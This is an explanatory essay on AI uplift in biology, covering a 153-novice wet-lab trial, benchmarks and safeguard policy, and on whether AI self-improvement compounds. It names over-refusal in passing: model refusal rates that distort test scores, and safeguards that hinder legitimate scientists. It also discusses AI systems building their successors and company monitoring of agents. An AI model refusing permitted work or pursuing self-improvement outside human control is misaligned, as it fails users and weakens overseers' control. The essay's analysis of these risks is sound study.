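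The questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that newer models know more about laboratory work. The trend is less clear on SecureBio's other tests, because some models refuse to answer many of the questions. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2%, excluding the roughly 16% of questions it refused, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would score about 48%, below GPT-5.5.

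Many questions have also become too easy to separate one model from another. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared generations of models using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. An average score can hide these gains.

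Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than novices using them, so some participants would have scored higher if they had submitted the model's answer unchanged.

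Developers have begun testing skills that come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents must interpret raw experimental data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have seen them in training, so the test measures judgement better than most. Another test measures how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, but only in simulation.

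### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested novices in a physical laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

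The participants worked on five tasks with low-risk materials for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them only safety training and four hours of training in using AI. The models' safety filters were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence modelled on the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, and five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain account from the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

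| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also grew them about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because the same people took the steps in sequence, so anyone who got ahead early would count again at each later step.

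The main result is based on nine people who succeeded. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would therefore probably have missed a moderate benefit.

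The researchers later combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that accounted for the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28% could with it, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 15% or as high as 52%.

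These results make a fivefold effect unlikely but are consistent with a doubling or with no benefit. The same model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the effect on the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 across the three core tasks, which would give a factor of nearly 3.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, partly funded the study, and those companies might prefer to hear that their models are safe. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance and wrote their analysis before learning who was in which group, so the result would have been hard to steer.

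### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The trial's participants could use models including o3, which outscored 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's test. This help did not measurably improve their chances of finishing the core sequence.

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. Over the weeks, people in the AI group found the models less helpful, while those without AI became more convinced that they were missing out.

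But the models also gave a lot of wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It looked at an early step of the DNA task, choosing which pieces to join, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, of whom only 12 completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

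Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of all 56.

This suggests that a better model could have helped considerably. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials. If all 60 had received a sound plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who arrived at a sound plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. But sound advice on this step would not have made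 anybody better at the other core tasks.

The wrong advice did more harm because the participants were novices, who may spend a week acting on a bad suggestion that an expert would often notice. In growing cells, participants who used the models heavily succeeded about as often as those who used them lightly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one for signs of trouble.

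The trial may understate what a determined person could do, since an attacker might practise for longer than 156 hours or get better at questioning the models. It may also overstate what such a person could do, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory stocked with everything they needed, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory themselves.

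### What the companies' ratings cover

In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI began treating a new system as High for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework. The High level reflects concern that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI called the rating a precaution, meaning that the company could not rule out such help, not that anyone had observed it.

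Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and a higher one, called CB-2, for novel ones. In June 2026, it said that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

The novice trial can't confirm or refute that statement. A well-resourced group would have a laboratory and trained staff who could spot a model's errors and carry out its good suggestions, so a model that does little for a beginner might still save the group months. But the group could also do more without AI, which leaves less for a model to add.

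### Whether to wait for proof

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because the programs that screen for dangerous requests probably took months to develop. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the trial, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran. By the time a trial reveals a serious danger, people may have been using the model for months.

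The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026): unnecessary safeguards hinder legitimate scientists whose questions a model refuses, while missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help in making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases show that some people want such help, but not that Claude would have made a difference.

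Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells growing without a teacher. But only 12% of that group managed the last core task, even though they had all the supplies.

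Sceptics reply that a model can cross a threshold in tests without making anybody more dangerous. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* says that AI performance on biological tests has been improving markedly, but that the effect on the actual risk to society is still unclear. War on the Rocks adds that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, but that nobody can manufacture a virus without access to vital supplies.

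The experts' forecasts also give some support to the sceptics. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the actual result, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

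Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems right because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Both sides can be right, because it takes less evidence to justify a safeguard than to show that a model is dangerous. Even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify screening requests, particularly when a company can relax the screening later. Nobody can add screening to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But a precautionary rating is not evidence that a novice could build a weapon, and people who cite it that way overstate what the company found.

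### The trial that would help most

Repeating the trial with 2026 models would show whether higher scores and better advice now lead to better laboratory work. The trial should keep one group on mid-2025 models and another with only the internet. Otherwise, a better result might only mean that people have become more skilled at using AI. A further group could use the new models with their normal safeguards on, to show how much protection the safeguards provide.

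The trial would also have to be larger. If *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation gives

people needed per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, the formula gives:

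| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times | 9.4% | about 1,500 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 100 |
| 5 times | 33% | about 30 |

Confirming an effect as small as 1.42-fold on the whole sequence is hardly practical, but a trial could feasibly confirm a doubling. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million. A trial with two groups of 320 people would cost about $8 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of people, and probably less, since METR says that most of the costs are fixed. METR would like to see such trials about every six months and considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

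Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters in advance how the results of a repeat would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 more expected deaths in a single year. The forecasters did not think this result likely, and predicted that only 7% of novices would succeed with 2026 models. A large trial that found little or no benefit would be good evidence that the ratings overstate the danger from novices.

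A trial with novices would not show how much AI helps people who already have training, which is the subject of Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5. METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

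## Whether the gains compound from one generation to the next

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by finding a better way to divide up matrices. This saves time on every training run but doesn't by itself lead to other improvements, so Google may have gained nothing more from it. If Google used the saved time to train a better Gemini, and that model helped AlphaEvolve find another saving, the first gain would have led to a second. Whether progress speeds up once or keeps getting faster depends on how large the second gain is compared with the first.

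### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose each gain leads to another gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total, in multiples of the first gain, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 the total is twice the first gain, and at *r* = 0.9 it is ten times. At 1 or above the gains never shrink, so the formula sets no limit on the total.

| *r* | Total after 2 gains | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
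|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | no limit |

The results for 0.9 and 1.1 are very different in the last column, but after two gains the totals are 1.9 and 2.1, too close to distinguish with current measurements. A company could be above or below 1 for several generations of models without knowing which.

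The same sum applies to the pace of progress. If people's own work produces one unit of progress per generation, and each unit adds *r* more in the next, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − *r*) units per generation. With *r* = 0.5, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be from people's work alone, and then stops speeding up.

### What determines the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call such a speed-up a self-sustaining acceleration. It doesn't require AI to do all the research, and it is much less extreme than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time.

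In their model, better algorithms affect later research in two ways. The first is that each discovery can make the next one easier or harder, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, discoveries have generally become harder to make. The second is the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI models more capable and those models help to find better algorithms.

The strength of each link in the loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The 1% improvement then speeds up discovery by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. Because the elasticities multiply, one that is close to zero is enough to stop the gains from compounding. For example, a much more capable model adds little if its experiments have to wait for chips.

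To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into a product of three terms, which plays the part of *r*:

*r* = (return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability)

They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year. This makes the return to research 1, so doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. The effect of algorithms on capability comes from Epoch AI's index, where making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points. The middle term, the effect of capability on research productivity, is the hardest to estimate. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate that each index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more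 than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI coding help. Anthropic's staff later estimated their own speed-up at fourfold, which matches 9% growth per point compounded over 16 points. The staff were describing Mythos Preview, though, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the extra seven points would raise research effort 1.85-fold instead of the threefold needed. On a logarithmic scale that is 56% of the original gain, so *r* is about 0.56.

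Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Kwa's central estimate was that Anthropic's researchers were sped up by a factor of about 2.5, and his colleague Nate Rush's figures implied about 1.6. These estimates measure how much faster people work, and people are only one input to research.

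However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and what matters is the return now. If the return per point rose steadily from zero, it would now be about twice its average:

| Assumed research speed-up | Average return per point | Average *r* | *r* now, if the return rose steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 | 6% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 1.6 | 3% | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The conclusion that the loop falls short therefore depends partly on Anthropic's staff having overestimated their speed-up, which they probably did. Some evidence also suggests that the return has been rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to increase that share so much unless it thought the models were becoming much more useful.

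The calculation also leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Including it would make the total feedback stronger.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

The core loop needs models to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in narrow capabilities, mostly in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

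That is little reassurance about cyberattacks, because hacking is also easy to check. Laboratory work is slower and messier. Compounding could therefore make models much better at hacking well before it made them much more helpful to a novice trying to grow a virus.

Even a narrow acceleration may be temporary. If a kernel already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, further searching can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law also applies. If AI can improve only one part of training, the other parts soon account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts improving the other parts.

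### How long each cycle takes

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different route and adds the time it takes for a gain to come back as better research. He calls his measure a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects:

reproduction number = (share of the gain that reaches the successor × gain in research productivity) / (rate at which progress gets harder)

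The first term covers everything that happens between an AI system's suggestion and a finished model, including review, testing and training. If the gain is 3, the difficulty is 2 and half the gain gets through, the reproduction number is 0.75. If 80% gets through, it is 1.2. A company could therefore raise the number above 1 just by getting better at checking and using what its models produce. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed one benchmark's automatic tests.

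However many chips and researchers a company has, an extra improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. Burtsev uses a cycle of six months as a plausible example. The shortest time in which an extra improvement could double is then:

| Reproduction number | Six-month cycle | Three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 5 months |
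| 2.0 | 6 months | 3 months |

Progress need not explode suddenly when the reproduction number passes 1. Just above 1, the effect would at first look like ordinary progress. Burtsev also warns that fast progress doesn't prove the number is above 1, because a company can progress quickly by spending more money while its number stays below 1.

The number can also fall again as the remaining ideas get harder to find. In Burtsev's simulations without a loop, AI takes 72 years to go from broadly human-level ability to far beyond it. A weak loop that never crosses 1 shortens this to 53 years, and the strongest loop shortens it to less than six months. Burtsev chose the loop strengths for illustration, so these times are not forecasts, but they show that a loop can speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself.

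Gains can also sustain themselves across companies when they would not within any one company. Suppose each unit of gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 at the same laboratory and, through published methods, departing staff or distillation, 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, but together they have one of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. This makes Anthropic's reason for withholding its methods more plausible.

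### Does METR's November result change the inputs?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and a feedback loop too weak to run away could explain this. If the whole increase came from the loop and the pace had already settled, *r* would be about 0.47. If the company had instead been through only one round of feedback, the pace would be 1 + *r*, and *r* would be 0.9. Both values are below 1, and both would be lower if AI caused only part of the increase. But METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 3, in which case a single round would put *r* at 2.

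The result also affects the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, which is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort. METR found that training compute did not grow faster, so Anthropic's algorithms presumably improved faster than before. But research effort probably grew faster too, once the company was running large numbers of agents. If the growth rate of algorithms doubled and that of research effort tripled, the return would fall from 1 to about 0.67, and the loop would be weaker than the September calculation assumed. The formula also assumes steady progress, which Anthropic no longer seems to have.

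The staff polls bear on the missing middle term. Employees' self-reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If research productivity really doubled and the newer model scored less than about five points higher, the return would pass the 15% threshold. But Infobae notes that METR objected to the polls partly because one person's improvement is not the same as the whole company speeding up. The November result makes a strong loop more plausible, but it doesn't show that *r* has reached 1.

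### The case for compounding

The strongest argument for compounding is that the loop has been getting stronger and METR found nothing that would soon stop it. thezvi says that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. He also says the current pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd had earlier thought that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to cause a large acceleration.

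People inside the companies expect something similar. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Outside forecasters were more doubtful when METR asked them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median "superforecaster" gave 8%. Those forecasts are now old, and what METR's own researchers found at Anthropic surprised them.

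But extrapolation is weakest on the most important question, whether the gains will compound. Staff gave Claude the work it could already do, so the share of tasks it automates may rise more slowly once the remaining ones call for judgement. Even full automation wouldn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but in Cunningham and colleagues' model it may not, because ideas can get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

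### The case for limits

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If AI researchers propose ten times as many ideas and the company can test only twice as many, most of the extra ideas will have to wait to be tested. An attempt to estimate how far additional labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

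Some algorithmic improvements also don't help much until training runs get larger. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An automated laboratory might therefore discover excellent methods but wait years for the chips needed to use them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and could make that wait longer.

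Data could be another limit. Better filtering of existing text is largely a one-time gain, though AI may be able to keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning. Many people who use agents to improve algorithms have noticed diminishing returns, as the agents find the easy improvements and then slow down. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the agents' time horizon on real tasks stayed flat, which would also count against a strong feedback loop.

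Another reason for doubt is the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. A new method can speed up progress for a year or two without gains compounding from one generation to the next, and to outsiders this would look much like compounding.

### Have discoveries sped up elsewhere?

If AI is making research faster in general, public records should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, looked for a change of pace in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. The clearest change was in the number of security flaws that people reported:

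| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

Many of the new flaws are minor, but in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the number rated above "low" rose from 2 to 14. AI is credited with finding 42% of the cURL flaws but only 1.3% of Microsoft's, so the increase may have other causes, or people may not say when they used AI. Attackers have not kept up so far. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws known to have been exploited rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number reported rose 45%. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

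METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated too, though the evidence is weaker. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server almost doubled between January and July, but more papers may not mean more important results. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, and the solution was a counterexample.

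Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI development, and there METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and is not improving any faster. In a public competition to train a small language model quickly, AI made five contributions, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress.

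This is puzzling if AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. One explanation is that people have spent far more money on using AI to find security flaws. Another is that companies keep their best algorithms secret, which METR considers quite plausible. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders build frontier language models. METR used AI agents to collect the data and warns that errors probably remain. The study is some evidence against a powerful feedback loop in AI research generally, but it can't rule one out inside the companies where it would be strongest.

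### Weak and strong recursion

Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's finding makes it more urgent for regulators to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, proposes distinguishing weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. Ball says weak recursion is the historical norm and strong recursion has never happened, as far as anyone knows.

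He accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. He also points out that Anthropic has to pay for the computing power its agents use, so the money it can raise limits how much research they do.

The distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful for asking who is in control, but not for predicting how fast progress will be. In both formal models, weak recursion can sustain itself while people still make the important decisions, provided each gain brings a large enough further gain. Strong recursion could still stall if ideas became too hard to find. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year than any so far, and could significantly increase the risks from the most capable systems.

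### Less time to prepare

A single speed-up leaves less time between the first signs of a dangerous capability and its arrival. Suppose a company needs eight months to build and test its safeguards, and starts when its models are ten index points short of a dangerous level. If the models gain 15 points a year, the safeguards are ready just in time. At 1.9 times that pace, the models reach the dangerous level in about four months.

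The company can adapt to a single speed-up by starting 19 points early instead of ten. If the gains compound, that margin would soon be too small, and the company would have to keep starting earlier, when it knew less about what the dangerous model would be like. Falling behind could also have worse consequences. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small lead in technical skill could turn into a large gap in power between companies or countries.

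AI can speed up the safeguards too. Ball notes that every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents, improve its own security and carry out safety research. AI helps most with work that software can do entirely, and less with work that depends on people, such as the volunteers who patch open-source software or the team that ran the novice biology trial. Legislatures are also unlikely to speed up as much as AI research does.

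### Slowing the pace or restricting the loop

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary global slowdown, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it.

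Ball objects to a different policy, a ban on using AI to make better AI. He argues that the same skills that make models dangerous could lead to new medicines and materials, and that safety research itself might become impossible without AI. He and Amodei still agree on a good deal, because Ball also wants laws to keep people in practical control of AI development and supports embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of serious incidents.

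In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, cutting the money and chips that go into research leaves the reproduction number unchanged, so it would delay the gains without stopping them from compounding. Making companies wait longer between generations, for example to test each model before using it to build the next, would limit the compounding more directly. With a reproduction number of 1.5, lengthening the cycle from six months to a year would raise the minimum doubling time from 10 months to 20. A complete ban on using AI to build its successors would stop the loop, but it would also take AI away from the people building safeguards. It would also be hard to define at a company where Claude writes more than 80% of the code.

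On present evidence, a slower pace with outside evaluators is easier to justify than a ban, because nobody has shown that the loop sustains itself and AI help is valuable for safety. The case for restricting AI's part in research would be much stronger if evaluators found that each new model added more to research productivity than the last, and that the return was near the 15% threshold.

But a voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain. A company that holds back alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and its gains may still spread through published methods or distillation. Anthropic's own case shows how strong the pressure is, since METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast in the same autumn that Amodei asked the industry to slow down.
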